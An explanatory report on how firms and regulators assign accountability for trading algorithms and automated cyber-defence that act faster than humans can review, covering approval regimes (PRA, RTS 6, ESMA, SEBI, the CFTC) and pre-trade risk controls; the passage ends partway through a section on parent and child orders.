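# Accountability for automated decisions made in milliseconds, in trading and cyber-defence

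## Why no person can approve each decision

Accountability for automated decisions concerns who must explain and answer for a machine's action when no person approved that particular action. The problem is clearest in trading and cyber-defence, where software can finish acting before anyone has read what it is about to do. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, and seconds or minutes to make a considered judgement. Competing orders can reach a stock exchange a few millionths of a second apart. Firms and regulators have therefore moved most oversight from individual decisions to the rules and limits under which a system runs and the records it leaves.

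In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of the terms of an order (whether to send it, when, at what price, for how many shares) with little or no human involvement in each one. High-frequency trading is its fastest form. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s. Market makers post standing offers to buy and sell, and earn the difference between the two prices.

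Automated cyber-defence software detects signs of an attack on a network and, without waiting for an analyst, acts to contain it, for instance by isolating a computer or disabling an account. One such product, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, limits the attacker's spread and leaves security staff in control of investigating, repairing and bringing machines back into service.

### How fast the machines act

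Psychologists call the minimum time a person needs to respond to a stimulus the simple reaction time. Francis Galton first measured it in the 19th century and reported times below 190 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) for young people responding to something they saw. Recent large studies have found longer times, partly because the testing equipment adds a delay, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). The healthy comparison group in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* had a median reaction time of 250 milliseconds for sights and 209 for sounds. A fifth of a second is therefore a generous estimate of human speed, and it allows only for pressing a button in response to an expected signal. Reading an order, comparing it with the market and deciding whether it makes sense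 takes at least several seconds.

The best measurements of trading speed come from *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), which uses the full message traffic between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest UK shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Ordinary market data show only successful orders, but these messages also included failed ones, so the researchers could see who had tried to do the same thing and come second.

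They were looking for races. When the price of a US share-index future jumps in Chicago, standing offers in every closely related security become out of date, or stale. Their owners rush to cancel them, and other firms rush to trade against them first. An exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, so somebody wins even if everyone saw the news at the same instant. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A human reaction takes at least 20,000 times as long. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races made up about 22% of trading volume.

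Those data are eleven years old, but newer work points to the same timescale. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) puts the decision time of high-frequency systems at a few microseconds. It reports that the most common gap between events is about 29 microseconds, nearly all of which is the time messages take to travel to and from the exchange's matching computer. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports gaps of a few microseconds between transactions at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, though its public data cannot be used to distinguish traders racing each other from batching inside the exchange's own systems.

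This speed is partly a choice of market design. Markets could collect orders for a short interval and match them together, which would remove the reward for being microseconds faster. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs that end the races, such as this one, would lower investors' trading costs by 17%. A person would still not have time to read the orders unless the interval were far longer than an active market is likely to accept.

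Containing a cyber-attack takes longer than making an automated trade. Microsoft says its software halts a ransomware attack (in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment) in three minutes on average, and acts only when its confidence that an attack is under way exceeds 99.99%. These are the vendor's own figures, and a confidence threshold is not a measured error rate. CyberExperts (2026) reported a time to disruption of 128 seconds for one incident, at the direct-selling company QNET.

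A person can act within 128 seconds if they are awake, at the right screen and not busy with another alert. QNET has a small security team and, according to Microsoft, relies on the software for the first five minutes of a serious incident so that its analysts can look for the cause. In fast trading, people are too slow to approve each decision. In cyber-defence, somebody could often approve the action in time, but only if the organisation paid people to be ready for every alert at every hour and accepted whatever damage the attacker did while they decided.

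Waiting for human approval is probably becoming riskier. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to under a day in 2026. The tracker measures how long defenders have to repair a flaw, not how long they have to contain an intruder, but having less time for either makes it harder to include a human approval step.

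### Five thousand reviewers

Suppose a trading firm's algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, and the firm wants a person to review each one for five seconds before approving it. The firm would need 5,000 people reviewing orders at any moment (1,000 orders per second × 5 seconds per order), plus others to cover breaks. Over London's eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, they would review 30.6 million orders.

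A rich enough firm could in principle hire enough reviewers to keep up with its orders, but each order would still wait five seconds for approval. By then it would be based on the market as it was five seconds earlier. Some orders would still happen to be at a sensible price, but the errors would work against the firm. A late order to buy at the old price goes unfilled if the price has risen and goes through if the price has fallen, often just when the reason for buying has gone.

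If reviewers simply reacted to each decision without thinking, which takes a fifth of a second, the staff needed would fall to 200. The delay would still be 20,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond race margin.

Hiring more reviewers would not solve two further problems. Many of the messages a market-making algorithm sends are cancellations, and requiring approval for these would create risk, because a competitor could accept the firm's outdated offer while the cancellation waited. What the algorithm should do next also depends on whether its last order traded. By the time a reviewer rejected one order, the algorithm would have generated about 5,000 more, many of them on the assumption that the rejected order had been sent.

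### What it means to answer for an outcome

Accountability is a duty to explain and answer for an outcome, with consequences if the answer is inadequate. It is easily confused with causing the outcome, controlling it or being legally liable for it. Say a programmer puts a wrong sign into a trading algorithm, which then buys when it should sell. The programmer caused the loss. The trader who could switch the algorithm off had control, as far as anyone did. The firm might be legally liable, meaning that a court or statute could make it pay or face other penalties. The accountable person could be the head of the desk, who approved the algorithm for use and now has to tell the firm and its regulator why testing missed the error. Showing that the testing was thorough and the error was obscure may be an adequate answer, even though the firm still has to pay.

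When a system acts in milliseconds, no person can control each decision. Whether this also weakens accountability depends on what people have to answer for. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, writing mainly about military systems, argues that it makes no sense to hold operators solely responsible for decisions they had no means of checking. More of the responsibility then lies with the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system could do. This seems right but incomplete, because when many people share a duty, each can easily pass it to another. That is why some rules, especially in trading, require firms to name specific people as responsible.

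Financial regulators have also warned that human checks on individual outputs are an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that firms must instead assign responsibility for the whole process (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), had already cautioned that adding a human to an automated process does not ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

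### Four levels of human involvement

In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. The toolkit is non-binding, as Regulation Tomorrow notes, and its scope ranges from older machine learning to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. It sets out four levels of human involvement, which a law-firm bulletin on Mondaq reproduces. These levels apply equally well to an algorithm that follows fixed rules. The trading examples here are illustrations.

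| Level | What the system may do | Example in trading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-control | Recommend only; the person uses the output or ignores it | A screen suggests a price and the trader types in an order |
| Human-in-the-loop | Act only if a person approves | The program prepares an order and sends it when the trader clicks |
| Human-on-the-loop | Act unless a person disapproves | The program sends orders while a trader watches and can object |
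| Human-out-of-the-loop | Act without human involvement | The program sends orders with nobody watching |

At the third level, a person is meant to be able to veto what the system does. They can stop an act only if the time between when they can first see what the system is about to do and when the act takes effect is longer than their reaction time plus the time they need to judge it. In a race on the London exchange, that interval is at most some microseconds, while reaction time alone is 200,000 microseconds, so a person could not stop the order even if they needed no time to think. For that order, on-the-loop supervision gives the trader no more control than if the system were out of the loop, though the trader can still stop later orders.

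Some algorithmic trading is slow enough for a person to intervene. If a program spreads a pension fund's purchase over a whole day, someone has plenty of time to notice a bad start and halt the rest. A cyber-defence team could also add a pause, say thirty seconds, between an alert and the isolation of a laptop. That would give a person a real chance to veto the isolation, but it would also give an attacker thirty more seconds. Isolation is also easier to undo than a completed trade, which has a counterparty who expects to keep it. Isolation takes the user offline, but CyberExperts reports that it is time-limited in Microsoft's product, so a late objection still does some good.

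A human can also be in the loop in name only. The Cipher Brief recalls Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, which ProPublica reported in 2025. US-based staff formally entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding what they were entering. Each change had a human approver, but one who was in no position to refuse it. In draft guidance in June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, described oversight as meaningful if the humans have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The escorts didn't know enough to be able to intervene. A trader watching microsecond orders may have the necessary knowledge and authority but still doesn't have time to act.

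### Approving the policy instead of the act

The alternative to approving each action is policy authorisation, in which people approve in advance the rules and limits under which a system may act. They approve an action envelope, which is the set of actions the system may take without further approval, with the bounds on each.

A trading firm might authorise an algorithm to buy and sell one company's shares in orders of up to 500, at prices within 1% of the last trade, as long as it never holds more than 20,000 shares. These bounds are the algorithm's envelope, and inside it the algorithm trades as fast as it can. An order for 600 shares falls outside the envelope, so software stops it or refers it to a person. A security team might let its software isolate any staff laptop for up to four hours once the evidence of an attack passes a set threshold, but require a call to the duty manager before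 it acts on a payment server. The envelope here includes the threshold and the server exception as well as the permission.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a similar idea, "human-in-command" setups, in which humans determine the high-level functioning of the AI. The FSB draft uses the same term for deciding how much autonomy a system has and setting its guardrails. It reports that some banks now "certify" AI agents, approving each for use within defined boundaries and recording its permitted scope. The Asian Banker interprets the FSB as favouring human-in-command oversight for agents because reviewing every decision does not scale. The final guidance, of October 2026, still keeps a role for individual approval. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, with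 clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. These triggers mark the edge of what this report calls the envelope.

The case for policy authorisation is that a committee can spend a week reviewing the rule that governs 30 million orders, when nobody could spend five seconds on each order. The case against it is that the committee never sees the situation in which the rule will apply, and if the rule is wrong, the system repeats the mistake at full speed.

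That leaves four points at which people can act. They can approve the rules before the system runs, set limits on what it may do, stop it while it is running, and review its records afterwards. In trading, the limits include pre-trade controls, which check each order before it reaches the market. In cyber-defence, they include the conditions written into a playbook, the prepared sequence of responses to an attack. Only the limits work as fast as the system acts, because software enforces them on every action. If a trading system sends 1,000 orders a second and its supervisor takes thirty seconds to notice a problem and use the kill switch, 30,000 orders will already have gone through.

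## Approving a trading algorithm before it runs

In trading, policy authorisation begins when somebody decides that a particular algorithm may run. In the EU and the UK, the trading firm makes this decision, but regulators specify who must take part and what those people must check. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. Its supervisory statement *Algorithmic trading* (SS5/18) covers the whole life of an algorithm and sets out expectations that apply in addition to binding rules.

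### From proposal to retirement

When a bank's London share-trading desk wants a new algorithm to make markets in large UK companies, the bank's board or its risk committee should already have approved a governance framework for algorithmic trading. The framework sets out who reviews algorithms, who keeps the list of them, who owns the kill switch and who investigates when an algorithm or a control goes wrong. A written policy defines what the bank counts as an algorithm and how it tests, approves and retires one. The board approves this procedure and can leave approval of the desk's algorithm to others. The PRA expects the board to understand which risk controls matter most.

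A trading algorithm needs at least one owner before approval. The owner is responsible for the algorithm's use and performance, and for ensuring that the bank has developed and tested it properly and uses it as intended.

The PRA expects algorithms to be tested by a competent team that had no part in writing the code. This is sensible because a programmer who misunderstands how an exchange handles cancelled orders will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass. The testers record any material differences between the test system and the live one. The bank also has to find out how many orders a second its systems can process, in both normal and severe but plausible conditions, and how long messages take to travel between the parts. If a risk control receives the algorithm's latest position late, it may let through an order that it should have stopped. If testing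 reveals a fault, the bank can repair it, forbid the algorithm or run it under tighter limits, and it should keep an auditable record of whatever remains unresolved.

Each relevant function of the bank then signs off on the risks in its own area. These functions include the front office (the traders and their managers), risk management, which has to be independent of the front office, and other control functions such as compliance, which checks that the bank follows the rules. For the market-making algorithm, credit-risk staff might ask how much a single trading partner could come to owe the bank in a bad hour, and operations staff might ask whether the back office could settle all the trades. The PRA expects risk management and the other control functions to have the authority to restrict the trading, so their staff should be able to refuse to sign. The bank must also have a minimum set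 of risk controls, including limits on message rates and on the size of orders and positions.

The approval covers only a stated use. The bank records the region, asset class, instrument, desk and portfolio for which it has approved the algorithm, along with any restrictions. If the New York desk wants a version for US shares, the bank should classify, test and approve that version as a new algorithm.

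The bank records all this in a single inventory of every algorithm it has. Each entry gives a short description, the algorithm's status, its owner, the scope of its approval, the dates of approval and retirement, a unique identifier and a link to the full documentation. A second inventory lists the risk controls, with the current setting of each, who may change it and how much it can change without authorisation. Staff who did not develop the algorithms review both inventories at least once a year, and the PRA can ask to see them. After an incident, the bank should be able to use the inventory to find out within minutes who owned the algorithm and whether it had permission to trade in that market.

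After approving an algorithm, the bank re-validates it periodically, more often and more rigorously if a failure would do more harm. When the desk stops using the algorithm, the bank retires it under the procedure in its policy and records the date.

### The matching EU rules

The equivalent EU duties are in RTS 6, a regulation that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, so the London bank has to meet both that version and the PRA's requirements.

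| Article of RTS 6 | What the firm must do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Set clear lines of accountability, including procedures for approving algorithms and updates, and separate trading desks from control functions so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading |
| 2 | Ensure that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and stay in continuous contact with people who know them in detail |
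| 5 | Have a person designated by senior management authorise each deployment or substantial update, and record when each material change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it |
| 6 | Check that the algorithm works correctly with the systems of each trading venue |
| 7 | Test in an environment separate from live trading |
| 8 | Before deployment, set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of venues |
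| 9 | Assess and validate its algorithms, governance and legal compliance every year |
| 11 | Have a designated person review each material change to the live trading environment beforehand, and tell traders, compliance and risk management about changes in how the systems function |

Article 8, on controlled deployment, requires the firm to write down much of what goes into an action envelope. The market-making algorithm might start by trading five companies' shares on one exchange, and the firm can widen its limits after observing how the algorithm behaves.

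For the annual self-assessment under Article 9, the risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit (where the firm has one) audits it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then remedy any deficiencies. Although the firm is assessing itself, the people who carry out the assessment don't run the trading desk.

Under RTS 6, one designated person authorises deployment, while the PRA's statement calls for a signature from every relevant function. Having a single approver makes it easy to find out later who approved the algorithm. Requiring several signatures brings in more expertise, but each signatory may assume that another checked more carefully. A firm that follows both has specialists who each answer for one kind of risk and one person who answers for the decision to deploy.

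### Why a click on each order does not avoid the rules

A firm might hope to avoid these duties by having a trader approve every order. Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic only if the computer sets an order's parameters, such as its price, with "limited or no human intervention". The firm could argue that human intervention isn't limited if a person has to click before any order reaches the exchange.

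The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, rejects this argument in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The click does not change the fact that an algorithm chose the price or the quantity. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if the software determines any parameter of the order other than where to send it. The definition excludes a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade. It also excludes a simple router, which only picks the venue, but includes a smart router that also decides how to split a large order into smaller ones.

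ESMA reasons that the danger comes from an order's parameters, such as its price. If an algorithm misplaces a decimal point in the price, the order harms the market just as much when a trader has approved it. The trader might notice the error, but someone who approves hundreds of machine-made orders a day will probably end up approving all of them. If a trader's approval were enough, a firm could also skip months of testing by adding an approval button.

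However, ESMA's reading gives the words about human intervention very little effect, and a firm whose traders examine each order could fairly complain that it gets no credit for doing so. The briefing is non-binding, so a court could read the definition differently. RTS 6 also softens the effect of ESMA's reading somewhat, since a firm can fit its governance to the nature, scale and complexity of its business. Few professional firms could stay outside the rules in any case, since ESMA regards professional trading without computer algorithms as an exception nowadays.

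### When a change needs new approval

Firms change their algorithms often, and repeating the full process for every corrected typing error would be impractical. The rules therefore distinguish material changes from minor ones. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile or compliance posture of an algorithm, system or strategy. After such a change, the firm must test again, and it must timestamp, approve and record the change.

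The word "may" makes the definition broad, because a change can count as material before anyone knows whether it has altered anything. ESMA gives examples of changes after which firms should consider retesting. Some are obvious, such as a new rule for setting prices, a different order type or a move into a new market. Others leave the trading logic alone: changing a risk threshold, switching market data supplier, or retraining a machine-learning component. A new data feed can make an unchanged algorithm behave differently, for instance if its prices arrive later or in another format.

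Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a firm requires full testing whenever a developer changes an algorithm's sensitivity to futures prices by more than 10%. A developer who wants to raise it by about 60% could make ten successive 5% increases, for a total of 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each step gets a light review, and nobody tests the combined result. The PRA expects firms to design their approval process so that it does not reward splitting changes in this way.

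The same thing can happen unintentionally. Many algorithms need regular recalibration, in which the firm updates their settings to fit recent market data. If a weekly recalibration always raises that sensitivity by 1%, it will be 68% higher after a year. Recalibrations usually raise it some weeks and lower it in others, but a long market trend can push them all the same way. ESMA warns firms to manage the risk that small changes add up to a material, untested change in the algorithm's output. It repeats the warning for AI, since algorithms that learn may adjust themselves far more often than once a week.

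A simple defence against both problems is to measure each change against the last fully tested version rather than the version that ran yesterday. In the example, the second 5% step would then exceed the 10% threshold, since the two steps compound to 10.25% (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025). This is harder when the change is to the logic, because there is no single number to compare.

Firms can also be vague about what they have approved, because RTS 6 uses the term "algorithmic trading strategy" without saying what makes one strategy distinct from another. ESMA is concerned that some firms could group many instruments and venues into one strategy, which can make a move into a new market seem like part of the existing strategy. It is also concerned that others could claim to have thousands of strategies, which supervisors can't sensibly compare or review. ESMA therefore describes a strategy as decision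 logic that pursues a defined trading objective, such as market making, and results in trading behaviour that a supervisor can observe and distinguish from that of other strategies.

### How well firms approve their own algorithms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in UK markets, examined how this works in practice for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review covers ten principal trading firms of various sizes, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, validation report and supporting evidence, then asked for more data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

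Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, and most of the firms kept complete inventories and had a clear, consistent definition of a material change. In some firms, a senior manager had to approve every change, material or not, so splitting a change into smaller ones would not avoid approval. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Many firms repeated the full process before using an established algorithm in a new market. Firms generally introduced algorithms slowly. The FCA's examples of good practice included sending small pilot trades to the live market and closely checking how the algorithm handled them.

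The weaknesses were mostly in the controls meant to restrain the trading desk. Some self-assessments left out elements of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. Some compliance teams lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how the algorithms traded, which limited their oversight. Some firms had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and deployment, and some had not properly documented what counted as a material change.

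Firms' testing varied widely. The better firms picked periods of market stress from the historical data and added new ones as they occurred. Others used unsophisticated simulations or considered too few market conditions. Some concentrated on whether the algorithm worked, and left the risk of market abuse mostly to surveillance after it had traded. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation testing, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed the algorithm. Under RTS 6, these firms remain fully responsible for the software they buy.

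The FCA reports these findings as applying to "some", "many" or "most" firms, so readers cannot tell whether a given weakness affected two of the ten firms or five of them. Its method was also better suited to finding missing documents and weak knowledge than to finding faulty algorithms. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. Its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), disclosed that it had also used attestations with two of the firms, and that it had made no further data requests since finishing the review. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms to the regulator that it meets certain requirements.

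The main argument for letting firms approve their own algorithms is that they know most about them. They have the code, the test systems and the people who understand both, and they can approve an urgent correction the same day. They also lose their own money if the algorithm fails. But they don't bear all the harm if it disrupts the market, and the people who approve it work for a business that profits from running it. The arrangement depends on control staff who are able and willing to reject an algorithm, and the FCA's review suggests that this is where some firms are weakest.

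### India: permission from the exchange

A retail investor who rents a trading algorithm has no risk department to test it. To address this, the Securities and Exchange Board of India's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) requires a broker to get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm before offering it, and approval for any later change. Every algorithmic order also carries an identifier issued by the exchange, so the exchange can trace the order to its source and, if necessary, halt one algorithm's orders without stopping the rest.

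SEBI does not regulate the companies that supply the algorithms, but they must enrol with an exchange. They act as the broker's agents, so the broker must handle investors' complaints about them. The requirements are stricter for a "black box" algorithm, whose logic the user cannot see. Its supplier must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the supplier changes the logic, even slightly, it must register the changed version as a new algorithm and write a new report.

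Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only above a certain speed, which Tiwari's (2025) *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August* gives as 10 orders a second. Below that threshold, orders carry a generic tag, according to Groww's *NSE Issues New Compliance Norms for Retail Algo Trading*. The tag shows the exchange that a program sent the order, but not which program.

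SEBI planned to introduce the new system on 1 August 2025, but brokers and suppliers asked for more time to change their software and processes. After one postponement to October, SEBI (2025) set interim deadlines and made the framework apply to all brokers from 1 April 2026. Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* describes brokers responding to the rules by developing their own products in a market that outside platforms had led. This may make it clearer who is responsible for an algorithm, but it also means that the broker who vouches for the algorithm to the exchange is the one selling it.

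The advantage of the Indian approach is that someone outside the business must approve an algorithm before it trades, and can later link each registered algorithm to its orders. The main drawback is delay, which can be dangerous if a broker needs permission to fix a fault. SEBI has told exchanges to publish how long registration takes and to provide a fast track for some algorithms, such as those that only execute an investor's order by disclosed rules. Suppliers also have to trust the exchange with their strategies, and SEBI has asked exchanges to consider protections such as encrypted submissions.

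Exchanges also have a financial interest in approving algorithms, because they earn money from trading. Mint reports that Indian exchanges rewarded brokers for higher volumes until SEBI ended the practice in 2024. Even so, Indian regulators seem inclined to give exchanges a larger role. In January 2026 the regulator of GIFT City, a financial centre in Gujarat with its own rules, proposed that exchanges there should audit participants' algorithms as well as give prior permission, according to Business Standard's *GIFT City proposes tighter norms to regulate algorithmic trading* (2026).

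### The United States: from source code to principles

In December 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required certain automated trading firms to register with the CFTC even if they held no customers' money. It would also have required risk controls at the trading firm, the broker that clears its trades, and the exchange. Firms would have had to keep their source code, the human-readable text of their programs, and give it to CFTC staff on request, without a subpoena. The CFTC could have inspected the code, but it would not have had to approve each algorithm.

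A regulator with access to a firm's source code can check the firm's explanation of a disruption against the program that ran. Trading firms saw such access as a threat to their most valuable property. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* recounts their fear that competitors might get hold of code held in a government database. Code also gives an incomplete picture of how an algorithm will behave, since that depends on its settings, the data it receives and what other traders do.

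The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016, reducing the three levels of control to two. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT*, the revision allowed staff to obtain code only through a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners would have to vote to approve either one. The CFTC expected the revised rules to cover about 120 firms and traders, 50 of them newly registered. The change did not satisfy the opponents. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, Giancarlo (2016) argued that the source code requirement undid any public good the regulation might achieve.

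In June 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted three to two to abandon Regulation AT, and they gave their reasons in statements published with *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). The chairman, Heath Tarbert, objected that the regulation would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while technology and markets kept changing. Commissioner Brian Quintenz said the proposed access to code without a subpoena was probably unconstitutional. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, conceded that parts of the regulation may have gone too far but thought it wrong to discard the whole attempt to identify and control the risks.

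The CFTC finalized the replacement in *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). Under it, exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. They must also apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for the purpose. The principles apply to orders that people type in as well as to those from algorithms. They don't require anyone to approve an individual algorithm, name its owner or list it in an inventory.

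Supporters argued that exchanges understand their own systems better than the regulator does and can update their controls without waiting for new regulation. The consumer group Better Markets replied that the principles were too imprecise to enforce and left key terms undefined. Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, another campaign group, also objected that exchanges' commercial interests may conflict with policing their customers.

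Commissioner Rostin Behnam doubted that the principles would change anything, since the CFTC itself believed that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. He pointed to autumn 2019, when data volume from trading in Eurodollar futures (contracts on US dollar interest rates) reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and began cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought that mandatory message limits could have prevented the surge. The episode also partly supports the other side, because the exchange tightened its rules without being told to, though only after the surge.

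The CFTC answered that principles are enforceable and that its examiners would check whether exchanges put enough money and staff into compliance. As evidence, it cited its 2019 action against the Options Clearing Corporation for breaching similar principles. That case concerned a clearing house's margin levels, risk management and information security, not the control of trading algorithms.

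## Limits checked on every order

A committee's decision to cap orders at 500 shares takes effect only when the firm puts the cap into software that every order passes through on its way to the market. When an order arrives, the software looks up the limits for that trader, algorithm and instrument, compares them with the order, and releases or rejects it. Many of the firms in the FCA's 2025 review ran these checks on an internal gateway, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. How useful the check is depends on what the software compares and on the limits people chose beforehand.

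### The five controls in RTS 6

Article 15 of RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*) requires five kinds of pre-trade control. ESMA expects a firm to apply all five to every instrument its algorithms trade, or to justify any omission in its annual self-assessment. The controls cover market makers' quotes as well as other orders, and the firm should not rely solely on the exchange's limits.

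| Control | What the software compares | What it stops | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price collar | The order's price with a permitted range | An offer to sell a £10 share for 10p | A sensible price on far too many shares |
| Maximum order value | Price times quantity with a sum of money | An order for £50 million instead of £500,000 | A large quantity at a price that is far too low |
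| Maximum order volume | The number of shares with a maximum | Two extra zeros in the quantity | A costly mistake in a share with a very high price |
| Maximum messages | The number of new orders, changes and cancellations with a maximum | A program that floods the exchange | One enormous order |
| Repeated-execution throttle | The number of times a strategy has run with a maximum | A program stuck in a loop | A strategy that does its damage the first time |

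One control often catches an error that another misses. If a trader offers 1,000 shares at 10p instead of £10, the order is worth £100 and its size is normal, so only the price collar stops it. Value and volume limits also catch different errors. A limit of 100,000 shares would allow an order worth £100 million in a company whose shares cost £1,000 each, and a limit of £1 million would allow an order for 100 million shares that cost a penny each. None of the five controls would detect a buy order that should have been a sell order, if its price and size were normal.

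A collar that uses the last trade as its reference price can also let the price move a long way in small steps. Suppose it allows prices within 5% of the last trade, and a faulty algorithm sells ten times, each time at 4% below the last trade. Every order passes, but the price falls by about a third (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Article 15 therefore requires price collars to apply both to each order and over a period of time.

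Article 15 also requires the firm to include each order immediately in its calculations for these limits. If a firm allowed 1,000 messages a second but updated its count only once a second, a runaway program could send many thousands before the limit took effect. Once the throttle trips, the trading system stays disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Article 15 also requires the firm to set limits on market risk (losses if prices move) and credit risk (losses if somebody fails to pay), based on its capital, strategy and experience, among other things. The software must block orders from traders who don't have permission to trade the instrument.

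### Limits on total exposure in the United States

The equivalent US regulation is the Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or that give customers access to one. The rule first requires controls on total exposure, which must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set financial threshold. Like Article 15, it also requires controls that reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, and it extends these to orders that appear to be duplicates.

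Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that "credit" thresholds generally apply to customers and "capital" thresholds to the broker's own trading. If a broker gives a hedge fund a credit threshold of $50 million and the fund sends buy orders worth $2 million each, every order might pass the size check, but the software should reject the 26th because it would bring the total to $52 million. The broker sets the threshold using its business judgement, but it should be able to show why it chose that figure and how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure.

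The US rule covers orders that people type as well as those from algorithms. Brokers may use manual checks only if the whole trade is manual, for example when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. In the EU, Article 15 applies only to algorithmic trading, though ESMA expects other firms to have some protection against erroneous orders.

The broker must keep its controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A customer who wants to trade more has a reason to prefer a generous limit, but the broker may have to pay for the trades if the customer can't. Only the broker may adjust the financial limits during the day, and it cannot hand control of them even to a sister company. It may use software from an exchange or another supplier independent of the customer if it checks the software and keeps control of it. As a narrow exception, the broker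 can assign specific regulatory checks, such as whether a client may trade a particular security, to a customer that is also a registered broker and has better access to the end client. The first broker remains responsible, and its chief executive certifies the controls every year.

The FINRA page *Market Access Rule*, from the industry body that oversees US brokers, lists ways firms have fallen short. Some excluded certain types of order from their price controls, and some let a trading system set their financial limits.

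### Who may override or change a limit

ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks, and it does not regard a block as hard if the trading desk can override it. It also strongly recommends adding soft blocks with lower thresholds. For example, a trader might get a warning at £500,000 and a refusal at £2 million.

Traders could also get round a hard block by raising the limit or by splitting the order into pieces small enough to pass. ESMA expects firms to prevent both. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the limits together, and risk and compliance staff should take part in any change. ESMA recommends that soft blocks take some effort to override, such as typing the order's details again. If traders trigger several soft blocks, the staff who monitor trading should get an alert.

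Sometimes a firm has a good reason to send an order that its controls have blocked, perhaps because a client is selling an unusually large holding. Article 15 allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. The trader who wants to send the order can't approve it alone, and these orders should be rare enough for the approvers to examine each one properly.

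Raising a limit widens the action envelope, so it deserves the same care as the original approval. Firms do not always take that care. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the London trading firm of the US bank Citigroup, describes about 985 changes that traders made to one system's maximum-value limit between January 2020 and February 2021. At least 31 raised the limit. The traders did not know that they needed a risk committee's approval, and had not obtained it. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access* describes firms that had no procedures for approving or justifying changes made during the day, or for ensuring that temporary changes were reversed.

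### When every small order passes

Traders often enter a large order, called a parent order, that an execution algorithm splits into smaller child orders and spreads over time so that they move the price less.

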